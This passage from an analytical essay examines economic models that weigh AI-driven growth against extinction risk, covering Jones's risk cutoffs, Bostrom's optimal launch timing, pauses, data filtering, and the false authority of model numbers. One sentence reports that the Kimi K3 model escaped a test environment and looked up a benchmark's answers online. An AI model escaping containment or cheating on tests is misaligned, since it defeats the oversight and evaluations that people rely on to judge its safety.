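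Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help them. In one scenario, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and much less after that. A planner who faces a 20 percent risk when the system becomes available should then pause for 1.3 years. If the planner could have the system now instead of in five years, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to take it now, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

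Adding time to a model can therefore favor rushing through the early stages rather than caution, but only if the burst of safety progress is real and somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom assumes the burst will happen, and the competition described in the previous section makes it doubtful that anyone could stop in time.

### Pausing Jones's AI

Houlden's extension of Jones also lets the planner pause before running the AI, which lowers the yearly risk from its starting value of 1 percent. With 30 percent growth under AI, a six-month pause that removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk changes welfare by between about −0.4 and +3.3 percent. The pause raises welfare only when utility is nearly logarithmic and either the planner discounts little or the pause removes 10 percent of the risk. In the other cases, the growth lost to the delay outweighs the reduction in risk.

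Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the danger falls by 10 or 20 percent a year. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but in many cases no pause at all. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error and had found local rather than global optima. Such a search can stop at zero because a short pause makes things slightly worse, even if a long one would make them better. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the post's table of best pauses, which he left unchanged, is unreliable.

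Even the corrected version leaves out option value, because Houlden's planner knows exactly how dangerous the AI is and how fast the danger falls. Houlden describes adding uncertainty about the risk as the natural next step, since a pause would then keep the choice open.

### Deciding by test results

In the last of Bostrom's timing models, the planner doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent and considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The test is weak, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. After each result, the planner revises the odds and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

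When the model includes testing, the planner chooses a rule for responding to evidence instead of a launch date. The rule allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and a late one if it keeps failing, which no fixed pause can do. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner no longer has to hold back safe systems for as long as dangerous ones. The planner gains from testing in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent.

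These gains are modest, partly because the tests are rare and weak. As Bostrom notes, they also depend on the people in charge being willing to let the results change their decision. A company that will keep its announced launch date whatever a safety test shows gets no option value from the test.

### What waiting costs

Some of the people who die during a delay might have lived if a safe superintelligence had arrived sooner. These deaths are a major consideration for a planner who counts only people alive today. The world may also become more dangerous during a pause, for example if AI systems just short of superintelligence make it easier to produce biological weapons. When Bostrom doubles the death rate for this period, the best pause in the scenario with a 20 percent risk shrinks from 1.3 years to under 7 months.

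Better medicine would have the opposite effect. If ordinary research reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, and people discounted the future at 1.5 percent a year, the best pause in the same scenario would be about five years. One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates the likelihood of such a medical breakthrough, which he admits could greatly change his answer. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any model in which superintelligence is the only way to live much longer.

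A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving while governments hold back the largest training runs, progress after the pause may be sudden and harder to control. Another reader replied that several of the dangers on Bostrom's list arise only when a pause fails, because a well-designed one would also cover algorithms and hardware. That is true, but a government deciding whether to pause has to consider the chance of failure.

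Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares the planner to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Even if nobody procrastinates, the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to want a launch soon, and when their preferred date arrives, their successors may want to wait as well.

In the reference case, a pause can also become permanent without any weakness of will. Ordinary growth makes people richer, so they have less to gain from AI and more to lose. After ten years of 2 percent growth, the cutoff falls from 4.9 percent to just under 4 percent. A planner who would have launched at a 4 percent risk today, but waits ten years and learns nothing, will then refuse to launch at the same risk. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since the refusal is correct by the planner's own standard.

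### The delay that renews itself

A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper worried that following the model could postpone the launch forever. If the average person alive always has 40 years left and the model's recommended delay is three years, then a year later the recommended delay will still be three years, because the average hasn't changed.

In the basic model, this doesn't happen as long as safety work makes progress. The advice depends on both the remaining risk and life expectancy, and the risk level at which the planner should launch doesn't change from year to year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years, so the launch date is the same.

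The commenter's worry comes true if safety work stalls while the planner keeps expecting it to recover. The risk is then still 50 percent a year later, and the advice is again to wait 9.4 years. In Bostrom's basic model, which has no discounting, a planner who stopped expecting progress should instead launch immediately at a 50 percent risk. That answer is alarming, but it comes from the ethical assumption that only the living count, not from the treatment of time.

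Modelers can answer the objection about learning and delay by including time, tests and the option to wait in their models, as several have done. A planner using such a model also needs to know how fast safety work reduces the danger and how reliable the tests are, and nobody has measured either.

The objection is right that the static models can't justify launching now, because a risk below the cutoff shows only that launching is better than never launching. But a risk above the cutoff does rule out launching now, since a planner who can wait can also choose never to launch, which would be better. A small, reversible trial of the kind Gans describes is a different choice and could still be worthwhile. The 4.9 percent cutoff is therefore at most an upper limit on the risk worth taking today, and in the learning example the planner should wait even at an average risk of 4 percent.

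## Whether AI's benefits and dangers come together

In Jones's cutoff model, one technology brings both the higher growth rate, g, and the extinction probability, δ, so the planner has to accept both or neither. Jones defends this assumption in the introduction to the 2023 paper by saying that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous.

AI's benefits and dangers plausibly both depend on how powerful AI turns out to be. If progress stalls, people will probably get neither a boom nor a catastrophe. But that doesn't mean every useful system is dangerous. Electricity makes electrocution possible, but a country can reduce the danger by insulating its wires. Many people who want to stop the most dangerous AI would happily keep the rest, and the cutoff model doesn't include that option.

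### What a safer alternative is worth

If narrower AI systems, built for particular jobs, carry no risk of extinction and raise growth from 2 to 5 percent, welfare in the reference case is 350 − 1/0.07, or 335.7. A planner who already has these systems gains only 6 units of welfare by moving to the AI that brings 10 percent growth. The highest risk worth taking for that step is 1 − 335.7/341.7, or 1.7 percent, about a third of the original 4.9 percent.

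| Growth available without the dangerous AI | Welfare | Cutoff risk for moving to 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Jones's comparison) | 325 | 4.9% |
| 3% | 330 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 335.7 | 1.7% |
| 7% | 338.9 | 0.8% |

The dangerous AI is the same in every row, so the model's results depend heavily on which alternative it is compared with. Because utility has a ceiling, the first few points of extra growth are worth the most. Raising growth from 2 to 5 percent captures nearly two-thirds of the total gain from AI. Even if the narrower systems carry a 1 percent risk of their own, the planner should reject the more powerful AI at any risk above 2.7 percent.

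The cutoff depends heavily on whether the narrower systems also reduce mortality. If the powerful AI halves mortality and the narrower systems bring only money, the cutoff is 26.7 percent, slightly below the 29 percent in the original model. If both halve mortality, it falls to 1.5 percent. Someone who wants to take a large risk for the sake of medicine therefore has to argue that safer systems could not produce the same medicine.

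Even if nobody can separate growth from danger, the planner may be able to choose less of both. Suppose each point of growth above 2 percent adds half a percentage point of extinction risk, so that 10 percent growth carries a 4 percent risk. Under the cutoff model, the planner accepts this AI because the risk is below the 4.9 percent cutoff. But expected welfare is 328 with that AI and 330.7 with a weaker one that brings 5 percent growth at a 1.5 percent risk. The best choice is 5.6 percent growth. If most of the danger instead comes with the first few points of growth, so that the weaker AI already carries a 3.5 percent risk, the planner does better by going all the way to 10 percent. Jones's simple model allows an intermediate choice, because its planner decides how long to run the AI.

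### Proposals for separating them

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into a principle for governing risky technologies. They proposed delaying technologies that increase a danger and speeding up those that make them safer, defend against them or provide a less dangerous substitute. For AI, that could mean funding software that repairs security flaws before building systems that exploit them, or using a model that only predicts protein shapes instead of a general agent that runs a laboratory.

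Others have proposed limiting which kinds of AI get built. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in 2019 that many specialized services could together provide the benefits of very advanced AI without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote in 2025 that developers should avoid combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Its signatories are therefore not choosing Jones's "no AI" path with 2 percent growth, so a cutoff calculated against that path doesn't test their position.

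The main technical objection is that general ability can be used for both good and bad purposes. A programmer who finds a flaw in order to fix it has also learned how to attack it. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) find that frontier models strengthen both cyberattack and defense, though the costs may favor attackers.

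Another objection is economic. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies will turn AI tools into agents, since a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and learns less from its own actions. If customers prefer general agents, a developer who sells only narrow tools loses business to those who sell agents. Separation would then be technically possible but would need the same kind of binding agreement as a limit on speed.

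### Removing dangerous knowledge from a capable model

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to separate useful from dangerous abilities in a commercial product. Anyone can download the weights of its Kimi models (the numbers that training produces), and the company cannot take them back. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

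The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The cuts may not have been thorough, and K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it may already have learned a good deal about hacking from K3's original training. Still, it's hard to explain most of the rise without some transfer from general skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint training across hundreds of domains, with gains in all of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated computer networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of these K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026.

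Moonshot's restraint had little effect on what hackers could download, because by Moonshot's count an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

But Kimi K3 itself is some evidence that AI's benefits can come without its dangers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its hacking lagged well behind that of leading American systems. CAISI, the US government's testing center, gave it 32 percent on a benchmark called ExploitBench. The Decoder connects the weak results to a White House adviser's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If those outputs contained little hacking, K3 could have learned general skills without learning much about hacking. But a single round of further training, even with the cuts, closed much of the gap.

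Separating AI's benefits from its dangers has worked better in biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models that learn patterns in proteins by filling in hidden parts of their sequences. They trained some models on all the data and others on data with no viral proteins. They then used the models to predict the effects of mutations. Such predictions could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

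As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when they were trained on all the data, but by only 0.071 when viral data was excluded. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Removing the viral data therefore had almost no effect on predictions for other proteins, and it worsened predictions for viral proteins more in larger models.

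But most of the average loss in ability came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Anyone with the weights and the missing sequences could restore what the largest model had lost for $80 or less of computing time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had filtered information related to biological threats out of the training data of ordinary language models. The filtering held up much better against further training than safeguards added afterwards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing it would also cost less than $100.

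Biology and hacking probably differ because facts about particular viruses are easier to leave out of a model than hacking skill, which is largely good programming. In both cases, publishing the model's weights makes it much harder to keep the benefits separate from the dangers.

A company that keeps its weights private has more options. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous knowledge in a single model, which refuses to use it unless the company's software inserts a special marker. The company could then give a medical researcher help that it withholds from strangers. Neither arrangement would work if someone stole the complete model.

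These methods also address only one of the routes to extinction that Jones considers, human misuse of AI. They do much less about a system that pursues its own goals. Kimi K3 had a low hacking score, yet in August 2026 it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Lowering the part of δ that comes from such systems probably requires limiting their autonomy and planning, but those abilities also make a general agent useful.

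### How much growth narrow AI could bring

Specialized AI systems have already produced impressive science without needing a general understanding of the world or any freedom to act in it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting system, beat the best conventional forecasts in 2023 on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested.

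Narrow systems can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed a program for designing safe medicines so that it sought toxicity instead. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX. This is little evidence about extinction risk, because a nerve agent can't kill everyone, but a similar change to a program that designs viruses would be more worrying.

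It is also uncertain whether narrow AI could raise growth to 5 percent, since "weak links", the tasks machines cannot yet do, would hold growth back. Jones, who went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, expanded on this argument in the version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer. Economists' computers are about 100 million times more powerful than they were in the 1970s, but economists' productivity has not risen as much, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

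In Jones's simplest example, the tasks that machines can take over account for a share s of the economy. If machines could do an unlimited amount of these tasks, total output would rise by a factor of only

1/(1 − s).

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output in half the economy would double total output, and unlimited output in 90 percent of the economy would raise it tenfold.

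The formula gives a rough test of the 5 percent assumption. If the economy grows at 5 percent a year for 30 years, people end up about 2.5 times as rich as they would at 2 percent. Automation alone could achieve this only if machines did unlimited amounts of the tasks that now make up 59 percent of the economy. For 10 percent growth over the same period, those tasks would have to make up 91 percent. The calculation leaves out new ideas that AI might discover, which could lower both percentages.

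A large set of specialized tools might one day cover 59 percent of the economy. Covering 91 percent would require machines to do nearly everything people do, and it is hard to see how they could without something very like general AI. Jones's bundling assumption is therefore fairly convincing for double-digit growth but much less so for the first few extra points of growth, which are worth the most in the reference case. But 5 percent growth is a generous figure for narrow AI. If narrow AI brings only 3 percent, the cutoff for the dangerous AI is 3.4 percent.

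So far, AI of any kind has added much less than that. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and calls the signs of higher productivity debatable and small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects on productivity. These results don't show what better systems will do, but they give a planner little reason to expect 5 percent soon.

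### When the danger arrives before the growth

The danger could also come before the growth. Jones now thinks that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". A large rise in output requires machines to do almost every task, but breaking one important link can do great damage. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering might leave most of the economy unchanged and still help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

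GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey of experts on computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. The median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if a single relevant AI capability was widely available, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and such a worm would be expensive rather than an existential threat.

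Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that even an explosion in AI's abilities is unlikely to raise growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress how uncertain this figure is. They suspect that many people who predict double-digit growth have not thought about how rich it would make everyone. Output doubles in 15 years if it grows 4.7 percent a year, whereas at 16.6 percent it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

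Moll and Imas are optimistic about the technology, and they agree that a standard growth model can produce an explosion. But they think this requires several things to happen at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI has to automate research so that technology advances explosively. People have to keep spending on what machines produce instead of shifting toward personal services or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in making it. Finally, AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of what it creates. Moll and Imas add that danger can make survivors poorer, whereas in Jones's cutoff model it affects only whether people survive.

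Slower growth lowers the cutoff, as does a delay between the danger and the growth. The table assumes that the planner takes the whole extinction risk now and that growth stays at 2 percent for a time before it accelerates.

| Years before growth accelerates | Cutoff risk if growth reaches 10% | Cutoff risk if growth reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
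| 30 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

A 20-year delay is not extreme. Jones points out that factories needed decades to reorganize around electric motors, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) attributes the prediction in its title to the journal article.

Others expect a much faster boom than the weak-links argument suggests. Jones and Tonetti (2026) built the detailed model behind that argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper for 4 percent more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable sometime after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by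 then.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The weak-links formula can give a similar figure if automation spreads quickly. Under that formula, unlimited output in 30 percent of the economy raises total output by 43 percent. That is growth of almost 20 percent a year if the increase takes two years, but barely more than 1 percent a year if it takes thirty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly automation spreads.

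Some of the people involved have bet on the outcome. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a wager on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and another skeptic. The optimists would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent, so taking the bet doesn't show that they think it is likely.

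In the reference case, the cutoff rises only a little when growth exceeds 10 percent but falls by about half when growth is 4 percent, so showing that growth will be fast would help the case for taking risks less than showing that it will be slow would hurt it. If the benefits will take decades anyway, postponing the dangerous system may also lose little, but that depends on why they are slow. Firms can reorganize, build power plants and train staff while using safer AI. But if most of that work can begin only once the dangerous system exists, each year of delay postpones the benefits by a year.

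## How model results gain authority they have not earned

Jones made up the 1 percent yearly risk behind his best-known result, and he said so in the paper. Someone who sees the result in a lecture summary or a news story may never learn that. A one-in-three chance of extinction also sounds more like a discovery when it comes from an equation than when someone offers it as a hunch. Critics worry that officials and executives will mistake such figures for knowledge.

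In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that the climate models economists use to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, give an illusory impression of knowledge and precision. He said that the modelers choose the discount rate more or less freely, have neither theory nor data on the damage from severe warming, and can say almost nothing about the chance of a climate catastrophe. The US government had already adopted results from such models in 2010, with a central figure of about $21 a ton at a discount rate of 3 percent. The same models gave about $5 at 5 percent and about $35 at 2.5 percent.

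The objection also applies to the AI models, although their assumptions are easier to inspect. An invented damage function is hard to notice inside a large climate model, whereas anyone who knows some algebra can work through Jones's cutoff by hand. But the AI models' inputs are even more speculative. Economists have some evidence about how much harm a degree of warming does, but none about how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction.

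In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to formal calculation when outsiders distrust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted stricter cost-benefit rules when it had to defend its dams against railroads, power companies and rival agencies. French state engineers had more prestige and could more often rely on their own judgment. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter writes. An AI regulator would face companies with large legal departments, so it would also have reason to prefer a calculated cutoff to its own judgment.

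Porter later joined Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in testing models, and 20 others in writing a manifesto on responsible modeling, which *Nature* published in 2020. They ask modelers to vary all the doubtful assumptions and show how the results change, to keep models no more complex than the evidence supports, and to admit what they don't know. One of their examples is a model of the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It combined 286 smaller models to assess safety over a million years, although the time water takes to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

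### One in three

Jones follows much of the manifesto's advice. His models are simple, and he shows how the results change with the assumptions. The table gives the total risk of extinction that the planner accepts in his simple model with 10 percent growth. It covers the two values he tried for the yearly danger and adds a third, half a percent.

| Curvature of utility | Danger of 0.5% a year | Danger of 1% a year | Danger of 2% a year |
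|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0 |

Only the 33 percent figure became well known. Jones presented it in a lecture in May 2023, and the Markus' Academy summary puts it among the four bullet points at the top. The warning that it is highly sensitive to risk aversion comes further down. The summary also says the model "requires calibrating the existential risk". Economists usually calibrate a model by choosing values that fit evidence, but Jones had no evidence to fit.

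Stanford's article a year later was more careful. SIEPR introduced the 1 percent as an assumption, reported that the planner never uses the AI if the danger doubles, and ended with Jones's caution that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. Even so, the article says Jones found that people would accept a substantial chance of the end of humanity. He got that result by solving an equation for a planner with log utility, without asking people what risk they would accept.

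In a September 2025 talk to a central bank audience, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones again gave the figure one in three, but for a different quantity. In the 2023 result, it is the total risk from running the AI for 40 years. In the talk, it was the cutoff, or highest risk worth accepting, for a single gamble on 10 percent growth. The two figures happen to be close. If the reference case used log utility, welfare would be 6/0.02 + g/0.02², or 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the cutoff would be 36 percent. The cutoff doesn't depend on any assumed risk, whereas the 2023 figure drops to zero if the annual risk doubles. Someone who hears only "one in three" can't tell which assumptions to question.

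Jones told the audience that this was a toy model and that "there's no way I would take a one in three chance". He concluded that log utility doesn't describe his own preferences. With γ at 3, the cutoff was half a percent, which seemed about right to him. But when he added halved mortality, it jumped to 25 percent, and he wondered whether he should accept that much risk. He rejected one surprising result and let another change his mind because extra years of life are worth more to him than extra money. A listener who remembers only the 25 percent would miss that he used his own judgment to decide which results to believe.

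### Bostrom's paper in public

Bostrom begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he writes near the end that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the precision of his tables makes the results look much more certain than those warnings suggest. If the risk starts at 20 percent, one table gives an optimal delay of 3.1 days when safety work removes 0.1 percent of the risk a year, and 4.2 days when it removes 1 percent a year. Another table gives an optimal delay of 783.8 years. The death rate in that model is 2.5 percent a year, so about 25 of the 8 billion people whose interests it counts would still be alive at launch.

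Even the more sensible delays are less exact than they look. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay in the basic model is 8.1 months. That delay raises life expectancy from 1,120 years with an immediate launch to just under 1,121. Any delay of up to about 3.4 years comes within 1 percent of the best result. Eight months is therefore barely better than three years in the model, but the table shows only the eight-month figure.

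Few people who publicized the paper mentioned such figures. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, reprinted the abstract without comment in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance" without explaining it, and adds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". It omits both the advice about the numbers and the statement about policy. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration" and a striking evolution in Bostrom's thinking. Bostrom had told commenters that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was the correct one.

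Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's paper in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He described the paper's main variables and Bostrom's doubts about pauses, and added a criticism of his own. But he left out the paper's restriction to existing people and its statement that it supports no particular policy. He also quoted Bostrom as writing that "it becomes clear" that developing superintelligence soon would raise people's life expectancy. The version posted for discussion has the weaker phrase "it becomes plausible", though Bostrom may have revised the sentence.

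The first commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would cite the paper in a "motte-and-bailey" way, making the bold claim that faster AI development is desirable, then retreating when challenged to the modest claim that a narrow calculation is technically correct. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom himself of preparing such a retreat, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

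Haggstrom was uneasy about Bostrom's numbers before this dispute. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might treat an earlier Bostrom calculation as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". In that calculation, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth more than a hundred million lives, which favored extreme caution. Haggstrom has therefore objected to large claims based on simple arithmetic on both sides of the question.

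The charge of deniability is only partly fair. Bostrom put "Existing People" in the title, and when a commenter complained that he should have stated his main assumption up front, he asked, "More up front than in the title?" But he also writes without qualification that the right analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition. That holds only if the interests of existing people decide the matter. Stating this condition alongside the analogy would have been more useful than another warning at the start, because people quote the analogy.

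### How people hear a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can interpret the same figure differently. They cite Lina Khan, who estimated a 15 percent chance of an AI catastrophe when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She offered the figure as an optimist's answer, but someone who imagines boarding a plane with a 15 percent chance of crashing would hear it as a reason to stop everything. In the reference case, 15 percent is three times the cutoff when AI only speeds up growth and about half the cutoff when it also halves mortality, so we can't use that case to decide who is right.

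Few experiments have tested critics' common assumption that numbers make officials overconfident, and some of the results suggest the opposite. In a study published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who received verbal ones. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

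Experiments with the general public suggest that modelers would lose little trust by showing their uncertainty. In a 2020 study, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a statistic lowered people's trust in it only slightly. The study did not test what happens when the number comes from a formal model with invented inputs, the case that worries Pindyck. Officials might well treat such a number with more respect than an analyst's estimate, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

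### Errors and referees

Readers and authors have found several mistakes in this literature. Houlden cautioned readers of his post from the beginning against taking its results too literally, and almost 16 months after publishing it, he disclosed an error in his pause calculations. He put the notice at the top and linked to corrected code, but the text below still concludes that a pause is worthwhile only under fairly special conditions. An audio version from April 2024 predates the correction.

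The mistake a reader found in Bostrom's table of delays looks like a copying error, since the neighboring column also lists 14.3 years. Correcting it more than doubles one delay but changes none of the paper's conclusions.

In a more serious case from forecasting research, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions about AI looked much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traces this finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts could find the mistake because the two researchers had published their data.

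Such checks catch errors in code and tables more easily than bad assumptions. A program can correctly calculate the consequences of an absurd input. For example, the 1-in-100,000 tolerance in Growiec and Prettner's working paper seems to rest on a subsistence level of a dollar a year.

Referees are supposed to catch that kind of problem. Growiec says seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees, and an eighth rejected it after obtaining two reports. Both referees objected that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support. One also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract to put into practice, and called it "overly absolute" to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. Growiec answered that the probabilities are subjective by design, since nobody can collect data on past human extinctions. He added that the central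 argument doesn't depend on any particular probability, because even a very small one usually justifies spending more on safety.

His answer to the complaint about probabilities is good, because the paper solves for a tolerable risk. He should have answered the objection about irreversible takeovers with more than a joke about action heroes, because permanence accounts for much of the loss in the model. None of the objections he lists concerns the value of consumption, which affects the results far more than the definition of corrigibility does. *Economic Modelling* published a version of the paper in 2026.

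Growiec worries that if journals refuse such work, the debate will be settled in blog posts and videos, and the public will conclude that economists see no danger. He credits Jones with using a "stellar reputation" to get the subject into a leading journal. If he is right, reputation affects which models receive the authority of peer review. But the two papers differ in many other ways, so their different treatment is weak evidence that reputation mattered.

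### Jones's employment at Anthropic

Jones now works for Anthropic, one of the companies whose products his models concern. According to the author note in his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, Anthropic contacted him about a possible job after the article was finished and in proof, and he would be on leave from Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research as a paid employee of the company from June 30, 2026. The note refers readers to a separate disclosure statement on the journal's website.

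Jones's main work on extinction risk predates the job. He wrote "Nothing to disclose" on the 2023 working paper, and both the journal version and the paper on safety spending appeared before 2026. Readers who suspect that the job influenced the new article can compare it with the working paper he released in January. In that version's abstract, Jones described AI as probably "the most important technology we have ever developed". The final abstract, which the journal's managing editor, Taylor (2026), reprinted in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, has the slightly more modest "most transformative technology of the modern era".

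The disclosure implies that Jones has had a financial interest in the industry since the summer of 2026, which readers should know when they judge his later work. It doesn't imply that the earlier models favor AI companies. In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, he proposed funding safety research with a tax on AI chips of perhaps ten times their price, and few AI companies would welcome that tax. The disclosure also can't show that his assumptions are sound, and someone who thinks γ should be 3 has the same reason to object regardless of who pays him.

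### Influence on decisions

There is little public evidence that a growth-versus-extinction model has changed a decision by a government or an AI company, though policy audiences have heard about such models. In October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), slides for a talk at the Hoover Institution, listed the 2024 article among its sources. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones co-leads a group advising the central bank on productivity and jobs. That gives him a route to officials, but the group's subject is the economy, and the announcement doesn't connect the appointment to any advice about extinction.

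Clark's newsletter shows that a senior figure at a leading AI company read Bostrom's paper and liked its conclusion enough to put it in a headline, but not that Anthropic changed any plan because of it. A company that already wants to move quickly might cite the paper afterward as a justification. That would be a misuse of the paper, but the model would not have caused the company's decision. By contrast, US agencies used an official figure for the social cost of carbon in analyses of actual regulations. No government has adopted an official cutoff for extinction risk from AI.

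### Authority without equations

Defenders of modeling can reply that prominent people also receive unearned authority when they use only words. In 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He gave listeners no assumptions to vary or calculation to repeat. People mostly repeated the surgery analogy and the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" from Bostrom's paper. Both might have spread just as widely if a famous philosopher had published them without equations.

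The equations let his critics test his assumptions. The reader who found the table error also calculated the best delay if people gave up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20 percent risk that safety work reduces by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. This result, which nobody could have derived from the surgery analogy, shows how much the advice to hurry depends on giving future generations no weight.

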